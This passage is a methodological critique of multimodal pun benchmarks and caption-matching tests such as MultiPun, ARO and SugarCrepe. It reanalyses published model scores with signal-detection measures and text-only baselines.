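The pictures in the puns and non-puns are well matched. Both include cartoon objects behaving like people, so a model cannot succeed by labelling every picture of talking fruit a pun. Explicative substitution uses the same picture as the original pun. The captions are less varied than those in PunBreak. MultiPun never replaces the pun word with a synonym, as in "We make a great fruit", or with a sound-alike, as in "We make a great bear". Sound-alikes were the hardest kind for most models in PunBreak. The MultiPun paper acknowledges that its negatives may not cover every way a model can fail.

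### What the annotators' agreement shows

Three doctoral students in computer science checked every item independently, using four criteria:

- **Image quality:** the picture is clear and shows the intended object.
- **Coherence:** in a pun, the picture fits the text. In a non-pun, the intended disruption is clearly present.
- **Ambiguity:** a pun really has two meanings, and a non-pun no longer does.
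- **Naturalness:** the caption and the scene are natural and plausible.

An item stayed in the dataset if at least two of the three accepted it. The researchers regenerated or discarded the others.

Fleiss's kappa for the annotators was 0.78, which the paper calls substantial agreement. If this refers to the decision to accept or reject, how often they agreed depends on the share of items they accepted. If they accepted half, chance agreement would be 50%, and two annotators would have agreed 89% of the time. If they accepted 90%, chance agreement would be 82% and actual agreement 96%.

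In either case, the annotators applied the criteria consistently. A good test needs consistent judgments, but they can still be wrong, or can follow from a rule that other people would not accept. That is a concern here for two reasons. First, the criteria for puns differ from those for non-puns, so the annotators must have known which label each item was supposed to have, and confirming a label is easier than deciding on one. Second, they worked for about eight hours each, which allows less than 22 seconds per item, and even less once the rejected drafts are counted.

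Such a check can miss mistakes in the dataset. One item pairs a picture of a soup bowl going bowling with the caption "Super bowl". It is labeled a homophonic pun on "bowl" and "bowl", although the two words are spelled the same and the pun is homographic according to the dataset's own explanation. Gemini 3 Pro instead explained it as a play on "super" and "soup-er". The paper lists this as an error, though the model's explanation seems at least as good as the official one.

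A better check on the labels would be to show the items to new people, without the labels, and ask which are puns. PunMemeCN did this, but *I See What You Did There* reports no human accuracy. This omission is common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 32.4% of 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks compared the models with people. For MultiPun, human scores would show whether the labels match what people ordinarily call a pun. If people rejected 95% of the non-puns, as they did in PunMemeCN, it would be hard to blame the models' mistakes on the labels.

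### Pictures that are still puns

People might well disagree with some of the labels on explicative substitutions. Someone who sees two pears holding hands above the caption "We make a great romantic couple" could easily think of "a pair of pears" and call it a visual pun. MultiPun labels it a non-pun because its definition requires the pun word to appear in the caption.

Such a rule is reasonable, but MultiPun does not always include it in the prompt. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions in the papers they reviewed were contested, and they recommend that researchers state which definition they are using and what it excludes. MultiPun's most detailed prompt explicitly requires the pun word to be in the caption. With the shortest prompt, the model must decide whether the image and caption "constitute a Multimodal Pun" without a definition of the term. A model given that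 prompt can defensibly answer yes to the pears, but MultiPun scores the answer as wrong. PunMemeCN avoids this problem by including a definition in its prompt for deciding whether a meme is a pun.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard these cases can be to score. Explicative substitution changed the caption "It's our first date" to "It's our first romantic meeting", and Qwen3-VL-30B still classified it as a pun. Its explanation described the picture as two dates (the fruit) holding menus, a play on "date" as a romantic appointment, and added that "meeting" could also mean the fruit. The claim about "meeting" is wrong, but the rest would be a reasonable account of a visual pun.

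The paper classifies this as seeing objects that aren't there, an error it describes elsewhere as calling an apple a date. Either the original item or this diagnosis must be wrong. If the picture shows apples, "It's our first date" was never a pun by MultiPun's own definition, because nothing in the picture supplies the second meaning. If it shows dates, the model saw them correctly.

### Captions that give the answer away

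Random substitution has a different problem, which is that it can produce captions so strange that a model might reject them without looking at the picture. It turned "You are my sole mate", a caption for two shoe soles hugging, into "You are my banana mate". No visual joke remains, so the non-pun label is correct, but the sentence makes little sense. Another example is "I'm your biggest lamp in the room", which also has extra words that the original pun lacked. Both captions were kept even though annotators were supposed to check that captions were natural.

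However, a model cannot identify the non-puns by oddness alone, because the pun "You are my sole mate" also looks odd and the explicative substitutions tend to be ordinary sentences. A model would wrongly accept "banana mate" if it accepted every odd caption, or "romantic couple" if it accepted every ordinary one. Using both kinds of negative therefore blocks some simple shortcuts that either kind alone would leave open.

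But a model could still do well on the homophonic puns without the picture, by using real knowledge of how puns work to notice that "sole" sounds like "soul" and "banana" does not. This is harder with homographic puns. "I'm your biggest fan" is an ordinary sentence unless it appears next to a drawing of an electric fan, so a careful reader of the caption alone would have little reason to call it a pun. A model could still guess that it is one because "fan" names an object and also has another meaning.

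This is possible because MultiPun never changes only the picture. Explicative substitution changes only the caption, and random substitution changes both. In contrast, VQA v2 paired the same question with different images, and the Hateful Memes Challenge included memes made harmless by replacing only the image. The equivalent for MultiPun would be "I'm your biggest fan" with a picture of a person cheering in a stadium. The caption would be the same as in the pun, so a model could tell only from the picture that the second meaning was gone.

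A text-only baseline would have shown how much this matters, but the paper does not report one. If a model did about as well from the captions alone, MultiPun would mostly be measuring its grasp of written puns. A sharp drop in its score, especially on the homographic puns, would be good evidence that it was using the pictures. On UNPIE's double-meaning puns, GPT-4 scored 97.6% with pictures and 95.4% without them, so its high score with pictures is weak evidence of visual understanding.

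MultiPun also has no hard positives, such as the same two pears with the caption "Don't we make a lovely pear?" They would be useful because several of the captions are jokes that probably appear many times in models' training data, so a model could be recognising the familiar wording instead of the wordplay.

### One rate for two kinds of non-pun

The paper does not report separate scores for the two kinds of negative either. Because there are equally many of each, a model's overall true negative rate is just the average of its two separate rates:

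TNR = ½ (TNR_explicative + TNR_random).

An overall rejection rate of 0.6 could mean that a model rejected 60% of each kind of non-pun, or that it rejected every random substitution but only 20% of the explicative ones. In the second case, the model might be counting visual puns that MultiPun's definition excludes. If it instead rejected every explicative substitution but only 20% of the random ones, it would be accepting captions like "You are my banana mate", which isn't a pun under any reasonable definition.

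PunBreak did report separate rates. GPT-4o rejected the two closest equivalents to MultiPun's non-puns, made with synonyms of the alternative word and with random words, at about the same rate. But PunBreak's sentences had no pictures, so a leftover visual pun could not have affected the result.

The overall rejection rate limits how much the definition could explain. If a model accepted every explicative substitution because it defined puns differently, its rejection rate on the random substitutions would be twice its overall rate. A model with an overall rate of 0.2 therefore rejected at most 40% of the random substitutions and accepted at least 60%. A disagreement about visual puns cannot fully explain a rate that low.

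## What the MultiPun scores show about eleven models

*I See What You Did There* tested eleven models. When simply asked whether a cartoon based on a sound-alike was a pun, seven of them rejected fewer than one in five non-puns. Four of the eleven are closed models: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four are open models that answer directly: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the older LLaVA-v1.6. The other three are open models that write out their reasoning first: GLM-4.1V and the "Thinking" versions of the two Qwen models.

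The newest of these models came out in late 2025, and the paper appeared in July 2026. Nobody seems to have published MultiPun scores for later models, so the results may not describe the best current models. The closest recent evidence is in *Puns Lost in Translation*, where GPT-5.1 found wordplay in 64% of a set of French translations, Gemini 3 Flash in 83%, and human annotators in 44%. That test had no pictures, and GPT-5.1 is one of the eleven models.

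### Three tasks and two framings

Each model did three tasks. In detection, which has the shortest prompt, the model only answers true or false. In localization, the prompt defines the two types of pun and gives an example of each, and the model must name the pun word and the hidden word ("pear" and "pair"). In explanation, the prompt adds a strict rule about what counts as a pun, and the model must also give both senses and a short explanation.

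The researchers asked every question with two framings. One asks whether the item is a pun and the other asks whether it is a non-pun, but "true" means "pun" in both. Xu and colleagues had used similar framings for written puns. The scores below come from the first framing unless stated otherwise.

### How the non-puns change the ranking

The table shows detection scores for four of the models on the 194 homophonic (sound-alike) puns and their 388 non-puns. The d′ score measures how well a model tells the two apart, and c is its threshold, where a negative value means a bias towards answering yes. Both are calculated from the published rates.

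| Model | TPR | TNR | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.933 | 0.379 | 0.588 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.979 | 0.268 | 0.569 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.974 | 0.134 | 0.526 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 0.990 | 0.018 | 0.501 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| Always yes | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | undefined | undefined |

On a benchmark containing only puns, Qwen would have ranked first of the four, with 192 of 194 correct, and GPT-5.1 last, with 181. But Qwen rejected only 7 of the 388 non-puns, while GPT-5.1 rejected 147. Answering yes to every item would give an F1 of 0.5, and Qwen's F1 is only 0.001 higher.

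Even GPT-5.1 had an F1 score less than 0.09 above that of a program that always answers yes. Its accuracy was 56%, while always answering no would have scored 67%. Llama 4 Scout, an open model, had the best F1 of the eleven, at 0.595, and also came first on homographic puns, which use one spelling with two meanings. The paper's claim that closed models outperform open ones is therefore wrong for detection, though it fits the explanation task better.

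The d′ column gives a somewhat different picture from F1. Gemini accepted more non-puns than GPT-5.1 did, but it also missed fewer puns, and its d′ is at least as high (1.4 against 1.2, a difference well within sampling error because both models missed so few puns). Rayeed and colleagues suggest that a d′ of 0.5 indicates weak discrimination, 1 moderate and 2 strong. By that standard, both models have a moderate ability to tell puns from non-puns, but their threshold for calling something a pun is much too low. If the signal detection model holds, a neutral threshold would raise the average of TPR and TNR from 66% to 72% for GPT-5.1, and from 62% to 76% for Gemini.

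The same problem affects other tests. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark in which language models decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function. Two small models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. They were about equally good at recognising when a call was needed, but the first would need to call the tool more often and the second less often.

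Because each pun has two non-puns made from it, we can also ask how often a model gets all three right. The paper does not report this group score, but the true negative rate limits it. Let E and R be the shares of explicative substitutions ("We make a great romantic couple") and random substitutions ("We make a great banana") that a model rejects. Then:

share of triples fully right ≤ min(E, R) ≤ ½ (E + R) = TNR.

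GPT-5.1 therefore got at most 37.9% of the triples fully right. It would reach that figure only if its rejections came in matching pairs, so the true figure could be much lower. For Qwen, the limit is 1.8%, or three triples.

Some people would count the explicative substitutions as visual puns, which could excuse many of GPT-5.1's errors. It wrongly accepted 241 non-puns, and up to 194 of them could be explicative substitutions. Counting these as puns would help Claude much less and Qwen hardly at all, because Claude must have accepted at least 73% of the random substitutions and Qwen at least 96%.

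### What the kappa column measures

The paper also reports Cohen's kappa and describes it as agreement between a model's answers under the two framings. The numbers show that it is something else. GPT-5.1 was right on 56.4% of the homophonic items and called 72.5% of them puns. One third of the items really are puns, so its expected accuracy by chance is

P_e = 0.725 × 1/3 + 0.275 × 2/3 = 0.425,

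and

κ = (0.564 − 0.425) / (1 − 0.425) = 0.241.

This matches the published value exactly, although the calculation uses only the first framing and the correct labels. The same formula reproduces the published kappas of all eight models that answer directly, to within rounding. For the three reasoning models, the results are close but not exact, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.

The description probably comes from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, where kappa does compare the two framings. In that study, GPT-4-Turbo rejected only 63% of the non-puns in the double-meaning set, but its kappa was 0.89 because it gave nearly the same answers under both framings. A kappa measuring agreement with the labels would have been about 0.64.

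The mislabelling affects how stable the models appear. GPT-5.1's kappa of 0.241 shows that its answers agreed poorly with the labels. If the kappa measured agreement between framings, it would mean that the model contradicted itself constantly. To see the effect of framing, we have to look at the changes in TPR and TNR.

### Asking whether it is a non-pun

All eleven models rejected more non-puns when the prompt asked about non-puns. On the homophonic items in the detection task, GPT-5.1's true negative rate rose from 0.379 to 0.577, while its true positive rate fell only from 0.933 to 0.907. GPT-4o and Gemini barely changed their answers on real puns. The paper takes this as a sign of robust reasoning, but both models rejected about 14 percentage points more of the non-puns.

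LLaVA changed the most between the two framings. Its true positive rate fell from 0.969 to 0.046, while its true negative rate rose from 0.023 to 0.956. It went from calling nearly everything a pun to calling nearly everything a non-pun. Its d′ was close to zero both times, and c moved from −1.9 to +1.7. A model would score this way if it could not tell puns from non-puns and answered according to the prompt's framing.

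A bias toward the word "true" cannot explain this, because "true" meant "pun" under both framings. Some models do have such biases, though. Dong and colleagues asked 16 text models both whether an action was wise and whether it was a mistake, so the same judgment required opposite answers. Four of the models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they were biased toward answering "No".

In the main test in *Represented but misread*, 18 of 21 models said yes too rarely. So the bias towards yes on MultiPun depends on the question and is not a fixed trait of language models in general.

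Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct's results show that a d′ near zero can depend on the framing. On homographic puns, the model accepted every pun and rejected 2.8% of the non-puns under the first framing. Under the second, it accepted 95.2% of the puns and rejected 53.4% of the non-puns, for a d′ of about 1.8. GPT-5.1 had a d′ of about 1.3 on the same items and framing. The change was smaller on homophonic puns, where Qwen's d′ rose from 0.2 to about 1.0.

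Qwen could evidently tell many of the puns from the non-puns, but its extremely low threshold for saying yes hid this when the prompt asked about puns. A model that says yes to almost everything leaves very few rejections from which to estimate its ability. Its score is still a problem for anyone who would use it with that prompt, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability altogether.

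### Why asking for an explanation seems to help

GPT-5.1 rejected far more non-puns in the later tasks. The table gives TPR and TNR on the homophonic items, in that order.

| Model | Detection | Localization | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.933 / 0.379 | 0.887 / 0.768 | 0.794 / 0.910 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.979 / 0.268 | 0.974 / 0.250 | 0.969 / 0.686 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.974 / 0.134 | 0.990 / 0.072 | 0.969 / 0.353 |
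| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 0.990 / 0.018 | 0.985 / 0.067 | 0.943 / 0.209 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.969 / 0.023 | 0.866 / 0.072 | 0.031 / 0.972 |

*I See What You Did There* suggests that naming and explaining the parts of a pun grounds the model's judgment in evidence. That could be true, but the explanation prompt also adds worked examples and definitions of both types of pun. It requires the pun word to appear in the caption, which settles how to treat the explicative substitutions, and it rules out items whose two meanings "are not genuinely linked".

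The order of the answer is another reason for doubt. The model has to write true or false before its explanation, so unless it reasons before it starts the answer, the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. Expecting to explain might still make a model more careful, but testing that would require a prompt with the same definition and rule and no request for an explanation.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on written puns, adding a definition and six examples without asking for reasons. On the double-meaning set, the true negative rate rose from 0.224 to 0.611 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 0.624 to 0.806 for Claude 3 Opus. Asking for reasons before the answer then improved overall accuracy for three of the four models they tried. So a definition alone can produce a large part of the gain, and reasoning may add to it when it comes before the answer.

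Definitions and the request to name both words did not improve Gemini's or Claude's localization at all. Both models improved only with the explanation prompt, the first to include the strict rule, which is a further hint that the rule helped. Separate scores for the two kinds of non-pun would show whether it did, since the rule should mostly affect the explicative ones.

GPT-5.1 became better at telling puns from non-puns, with d′ rising from 1.2 to 2.2. It also became stricter, with c moving from −0.9 to +0.3, and missed a fifth of the real puns. By the same kind of reasoning as before, it got between 61% and 79% of the triples fully right. Its F1 was higher than Gemini's (0.804 against 0.746) because Gemini was still too lenient. Gemini's d′ was about 2.4, so the scores are not good evidence that GPT-5.1 understood the puns better.

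LLaVA went from accepting nearly everything in the first task to rejecting nearly everything in the second. Its F1 fell from 0.494 to 0.057 because F1 is higher for a model that always says yes than for one that always says no. The paper attributes the drop to poor comprehension, but LLaVA's d′ was about zero in both tasks, so the first score didn't reflect comprehension either.

The paper's claim that written-out reasoning hurts small models and helps larger ones has a similar problem. The evidence for the small Qwen model comes from the detection task, where its true negative rate fell from 0.193 to 0.054 with reasoning, but the evidence for the larger one comes from the explanation task. In detection alone, reasoning barely changes the small model's d′, from 0.6 to 0.7, and raises the larger model's from 0.2 to 1.1. Reasoning made the small model more likely to label an item a pun, but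 there is no sign that the model got worse at telling puns from non-puns.

### Four kinds of invented pun

When a model accepts a non-pun in the explanation task, it has to say what the pun is. The researchers sorted these inventions into four types, which they call hallucinations:

| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pun word | Treats the caption as if it contained the word from a familiar phrase | Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "I'm your biggest lamp in the room" as a play on "fan" |
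| Sound | Claims that two very different words sound alike | Gemini 3 Pro said that "banana mate" sounds like "soulmate" |
| Meaning | Gives a word a meaning that it doesn't have | GPT-4o said that "banana" can refer to a pair that works well together |
| Visual object | Sees an object that the caption suggests but the picture lacks | Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct saw dates where the picture supposedly shows apples |

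The fourth example is doubtful because the picture may really show dates. In each of the other three, the model recovers the original pun ("fan", "soul", "pair") and then makes up a reason why the altered caption still works. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspected that models did the same with written puns, and here the models name the missing word outright.

These are single examples, though, and the paper doesn't say how common each type of error is, so they could be typical or just the most striking. As with the written puns, the explanations came after the verdict and may only be attempts to justify it. If Gemini were tested directly on whether "banana" sounds like "soul", it would most likely answer no. Nobody seems to have run that test, which would help distinguish a poor grasp of sound from a forced justification.

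### Finding the hidden word

For puns that a model correctly accepted, the researchers also checked whether it named the right words. The pun word is easy because it stands in the caption. The hidden word is harder. These are the results for the homophonic puns in the explanation task:

| Model | Pun word named | Hidden word named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.9% | 88.8% |
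| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 94.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 82.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.9% | 29.7% |

The percentages leave out puns that the model rejected, which inflates the scores of strict models. Multiplying by the true positive rate gives the share of all homophonic puns that a model both accepted and solved, about 71% for GPT-5.1 and 86% for Gemini. This calculation also avoids an oddity in the paper's figures for LLaVA, which seems to have named 83.3% of the hidden words but accepted only six puns.

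The paper calls the hidden word the bottleneck for puns based on sound. The gap between the two columns supports this, and Su and colleagues found a similar weakness in a small text model. But we can't use homographic puns for comparison, because their pun word and hidden word are the same by definition. A model that copies the word from the caption gets both right, so a score of 98% for the hidden word is weak evidence that the model recognized the second meaning.

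Some of the misses are also errors in filling out the answer. For "I'm so board", GPT-4o gave "board" as the hidden word but described its sense as being bored, so it had the right meaning and the wrong spelling. Llama 4 Scout named 84.0% of the hidden words in localization but only 29.7% in the explanation task. Its localization score suggests that it could identify most of the words, and the longer prompt may have made it less clear what to enter in the hidden-word field.

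In the localization results, Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct accepted and correctly solved about 74% of the homophonic puns but rejected only 6.7% of the non-puns, so it rarely noticed when the wordplay was missing.

One explanation is that models can do the first task by completing familiar phrases. A model that associates "You are my sole mate" with "soul mate" finds the right hidden word without checking how the words sound. If it does the same with "You are my banana mate", it reports a pun that isn't there.

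The researchers also had a language model compare each explanation with the reference explanation, and GPT-5.1 lost about 90% of the time. I wouldn't read much into this, since the references came from GPT-4o, which had been given both words and their definitions in advance. The tested models had to work out the joke themselves and were told to keep their explanations brief. *Puns Lost in Translation* notes that earlier research found language model judges tend to favour longer answers.

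### Pun-CoT: a more careful prompt

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, Pun-CoT (for "chain of thought"), adds three checks to the explanation prompt. The model should first describe the object in the picture without guessing from the caption, then pick out candidate words that occur in the caption. Finally, it should verify that the two words sound alike, or that the one word has two established meanings, and that the picture fits.

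F1 rose for every model, by an average of 10 points across both types of pun. But some of these gains have little to do with understanding. LLaVA's F1 on homophonic puns rose from 0.057 to 0.501 because it went back to accepting nearly everything, with a true negative rate of 0.036. Without LLaVA, the average gain across both types is 6.5 points. On homographic puns, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct gained 21 points by accepting more puns and more non-puns, while its d′ stayed at about 0.5.

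The clearest success was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, whose true negative rate on homophonic items doubled from 0.387 to 0.776, while its true positive rate rose from 0.943 to 0.979. The larger Qwen model that answers directly hardly changed (0.209 to 0.214). This difference makes sense because the prompt requires all three checks before a judgment but allows only the final answer as output. A reasoning model can do the checks first, while a model that answers directly has nowhere to write them down.

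That can't be the whole explanation, since Claude's true negative rate also rose, from 0.353 to 0.495, and GLM's fell slightly on the homophonic items despite its reasoning. The prompt also includes the instruction "when in doubt, classify as NOT a pun", which should make any model that follows it less likely to label an item a pun, whether or not it does the checks.

The Pun-CoT prompt also uses material from the test. Its warnings about the biggest lamp, the banana that does not sound like "soul", and the apples that are not dates all come from errors on MultiPun items. A few items can't account for a gain of 39 points, but the researchers designed the prompt around mistakes on the same dataset they used to evaluate it, so new puns would have made a fairer test.

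### Pun-Tuning: training on the non-puns

The second remedy, Pun-Tuning, changes the model itself. The researchers split MultiPun in half and trained open models on 222 puns and 444 non-puns, using both framings and good explanations for the puns. They kept 223 puns and 446 non-puns for testing. (The paper speaks of three models but gives results for four.) These are the results for Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct in the explanation task:

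| Type of pun | TPR before | TPR after | TNR before | TNR after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophonic | 0.943 | 0.732 | 0.209 | 0.948 | 0.535 | 0.798 |
| Homographic | 0.944 | 0.722 | 0.125 | 0.960 | 0.511 | 0.802 |

The "before" and "after" figures are not quite directly comparable. The "before" figures are identical to those for the full dataset, while the "after" figures are consistent with the held-out half. For example, the smaller Qwen model's tuned true positive rate of 0.556 equals 70 of the 126 held-out homographic puns. This mismatch is careless but matters little here, because two random halves of the dataset should differ by a few percentage points at most, and the true negative rate rose by more than 70.

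The gain reflects higher sensitivity as well as a stricter threshold. On homophonic items, sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.8 to 2.2, while the threshold (c) moved from about −1.2 to +0.5. Dong and colleagues saw both changes when they trained text models on correct labels. With the stricter threshold, Qwen rejected more than a quarter of the real puns.

The paper also says that tuning made the models less sensitive to framing, but its numbers do not support this. After tuning, the larger Qwen model has a true negative rate of 0.948 on homophonic items, and the table lists a rise of 0.196 under the opposite framing. That would bring the rate to 1.144, but a rate cannot exceed 1. The same thing happens in all eight tuned rows. Perhaps the signs are wrong, or the table compares the framings in the other direction. Even if we ignore the signs, half of the 16 reported gaps grew with tuning, and the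 larger Qwen model's gap on real homographic puns roughly doubled, from 0.267 to 0.548.

The larger worry is that the models may have learned to recognize how the non-puns were made. The same language model and image generator made the puns in both halves, and the same two methods turned them into non-puns. The instructions for random substitution suggest nouns such as "chair", "banana", "bicycle", "umbrella" and "book". A model could learn to answer "non-pun" whenever a household object appears in the middle of a romantic phrase, or whenever the text plainly describes the joke. It would then do well on the held-out half without checking for a double meaning.

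RoBERTa's results on written puns make this a serious possibility. It did well on data like its training set, but when the non-puns were edited puns, it did no better than always answering yes.

The tuned models' explanations won more comparisons with the reference explanations, which is one result in Pun-Tuning's favour. But the training data included good explanations, so the models may have picked up the style the judge preferred.

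I suspect tuning taught the models partly to look for a word with two meanings and partly to recognize the nouns the pipeline tends to insert. Each is a fairly simple way to do well on this data, and the scores cannot separate the two. Testing the tuned models on reworded puns, or on sound-alikes, which neither recipe produces, would help distinguish them.

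## Wrong captions that can be spotted without the image

Most matched negatives for VLMs are false captions. The usual test shows a model a picture with a true caption and an altered copy of that caption, and measures how often the model picks the true one. CLIP picks the caption with the higher match score. Random guessing scores 50%, and a tendency to answer yes doesn't affect the result because the model only ranks the two captions.

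This removes the problem that distorted the MultiPun scores but creates another. A model can compare the two captions without seeing the picture, and the false one may look odd.

### Swapped and scrambled words

ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) is an early and influential caption test. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built it in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* because older tests did not require a model to use word order. In those tests, a model has to find a picture's caption among the captions of many other pictures, and most of the other captions mention different things. When the researchers scrambled the words of every caption, most models did almost as well as before.

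Each false caption in ARO reuses the words of the true one. "The horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse", and "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". Two other ARO tasks scramble whole captions, and the model has to pick the original from five versions. One scrambled version reads "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair".

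CLIP got 62% of the attribute pairs right. BLIP, another VLM, got 88% right, but it was near chance on relations with verbs and gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

A model that treats a caption as an unordered collection of words cannot tell these captions apart, and the researchers wanted to expose that weakness. But a person can reject many of the false captions without seeing the image. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) quotes an ARO item that changes a boy playing in the park to "The park is playing in the boy".

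### Blind models in the lead

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, measured how much this matters. They used two models that read only text: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar model, which estimates whether a sentence is well formed. Each of these blind models simply picked the caption it scored higher. The researchers ran them on ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks, CREPE and VL-CheckList, and compared them with 17 versions of CLIP. Vera beat the best CLIP model on nine of the ten tasks. Here are five of the results, in percent correct:

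| Task | Best of 17 CLIP models | Vera | Grammar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 53.9 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| ARO, attributes | 63.4 | 82.6 | 58.4 |
| ARO, scrambled captions (COCO) | 44.9 | 59.8 | 74.3 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 77.0 | 85.7 | 68.5 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 87.9 | 82.5 | 58.0 |

The paper's claim that blind models outperform state-of-the-art VLMs is too broad, because the only VLMs it compared were CLIP models. BLIP, for example, scores 88% on ARO's attributes, higher than Vera's 82.6%.

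CLIP's low scores still show that it is insensitive to word order, because the scrambled captions contained an easy cue and CLIP made little use of it. High scores and improvements are doubtful evidence of comprehension, because a model could achieve either without relating the caption to the picture.

### How SugarCrepe balanced its captions

Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement, SugarCrepe, from the photographs and human-written captions in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They made its 7,512 false captions in three steps.

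First, ChatGPT rewrote each true caption, with instructions to keep the result fluent and sensible. It replaced an object, attribute or relation, swapped two objects or two attributes, or added an object or attribute. For "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the older rule-based method produced "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant". ChatGPT wrote "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman".

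Next, people checked the new captions against the pictures and removed any that were still true. Changing "child" to "girl", for example, does not make a caption false if the child is a girl.

The last step, adversarial refinement, removed items until the two blind models could do no better than chance. For each item, the researchers calculated how much higher each model scored the true caption than the false one:

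- g₁ = Vera(true) − Vera(false)
- g₂ = Grammar(true) − Grammar(false)

Each item is then a point in a square, with g₁ on one axis and g₂ on the other. The procedure divides the square into a 100 × 100 grid and pairs each cell with the one opposite it through the centre. If one cell has more items than its opposite, the procedure discards some of its items at random until the numbers match.

Suppose both models score the true caption slightly higher in 30 items, and the false caption higher by the same amounts in 12. The procedure keeps all 12 of the second group and a random 12 of the first. A higher score from either model then no longer indicates which caption is true. Neither does the sum of the two scores, because every combination of gaps is now as common as its opposite.

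On the finished benchmark, Vera scored about 49% and the grammar model 50%, while people scored between 97% and 100% on each type of item. The researchers left out two older kinds of negative: scrambled captions, which are very hard to make fluent, and captions with an added "not", which can be spotted by that word.

### What happened to the earlier gains

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had also proposed NegCLIP, a remedy for CLIP's weakness that trains the model further with altered captions in each batch, so that it learns to score them lower than the true ones. Hsieh and colleagues retested NegCLIP on SugarCrepe and on a set of old-style negatives made from the same COCO captions. The table compares CLIP after further training on COCO, with and without one kind of rule-made negative.

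| Negatives used in training | Old-style test, without → with | SugarCrepe, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Swapped words | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| Added "not" or "no" | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 |

Each row tests the model on the kind of negative it trained on, except that SugarCrepe uses added objects and attributes instead of negation. The gains are 17 to 38 points on the old-style test but less than 6 on SugarCrepe. The smaller gains on SugarCrepe are not due to a lack of room for improvement. On replaced words, NegCLIP closed only about a quarter of the gap to human performance on SugarCrepe, compared with nearly all of it on the old-style test.

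Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had learned to spot the oddities of captions generated by rules. It may also have learned something real about word order that applies only to simple swaps, and these scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the old-style test greatly overstated the improvement.

Even the SugarCrepe scores need careful interpretation. Ordinary training on COCO, without negatives, raised CLIP's score on added objects and attributes from 75.1% to 85.6%. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that methods trained on COCO may have an advantage on SugarCrepe because its pictures and captions also come from COCO. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline with the same COCO training, which the table above includes.

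### SugarCrepe without the pictures

Two years later, Udandarao and colleagues surveyed 17 benchmarks of this kind and found that blind models could still do well on many of them, including SugarCrepe. One of their blind models was LLaMA2-13B, an ordinary language model. Such a model gives a probability to each token of a caption in light of the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-likelihood of the whole caption C, which has |C| tokens:

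log P(C) = Σ log P(cₖ | c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

The researchers used this in two ways:

- Unnormalised: L_unnorm(C) = log P(C)
- Normalised: L_norm(C) = log P(C) / |C|

In both cases the blind model picks the caption with the higher value. According to the paper, the normalised version measures how plausible a caption is, and the unnormalised version is also affected by its length. Each token's log-probability is negative, so every extra token lowers the total.

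Suppose a caption has eight tokens that average −3 each, totalling −24. The phrase "and a robot toy" might add four tokens that average −2, because the earlier words make them easier to predict. The unnormalised rule would still pick the shorter caption, since the total falls to −32, but the average rises to about −2.7, so the normalised rule would pick the longer one. The normalised score can therefore favour longer captions, which means it doesn't measure plausibility alone.

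The audit's other blind model, BlindCap, was trained to write captions, first on a large web dataset and then on COCO. It received no pictures during the test. The table shows the percentage of items each model got right.

| Change to the caption | CLIP | LLaMA, normalised | LLaMA, unnormalised | BlindCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2 | 51.6 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Added object | 77.2 | 16.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
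| Replaced attribute | 80.0 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Replaced relation | 69.2 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Replaced object | 90.9 | 43.2 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Swapped objects | 61.4 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Average | 72.9 | 52.5 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

A version of BlindCap that had never seen a picture, even in training, averaged 82.3%.

Caption length explains the first two rows. A false caption with something added is nearly always longer than the true one, so a program that picked the caption with fewer words should do very well. Even the normalised rule, which scores 16.3%, provides a usable cue, because reversing it would score 83.7%.

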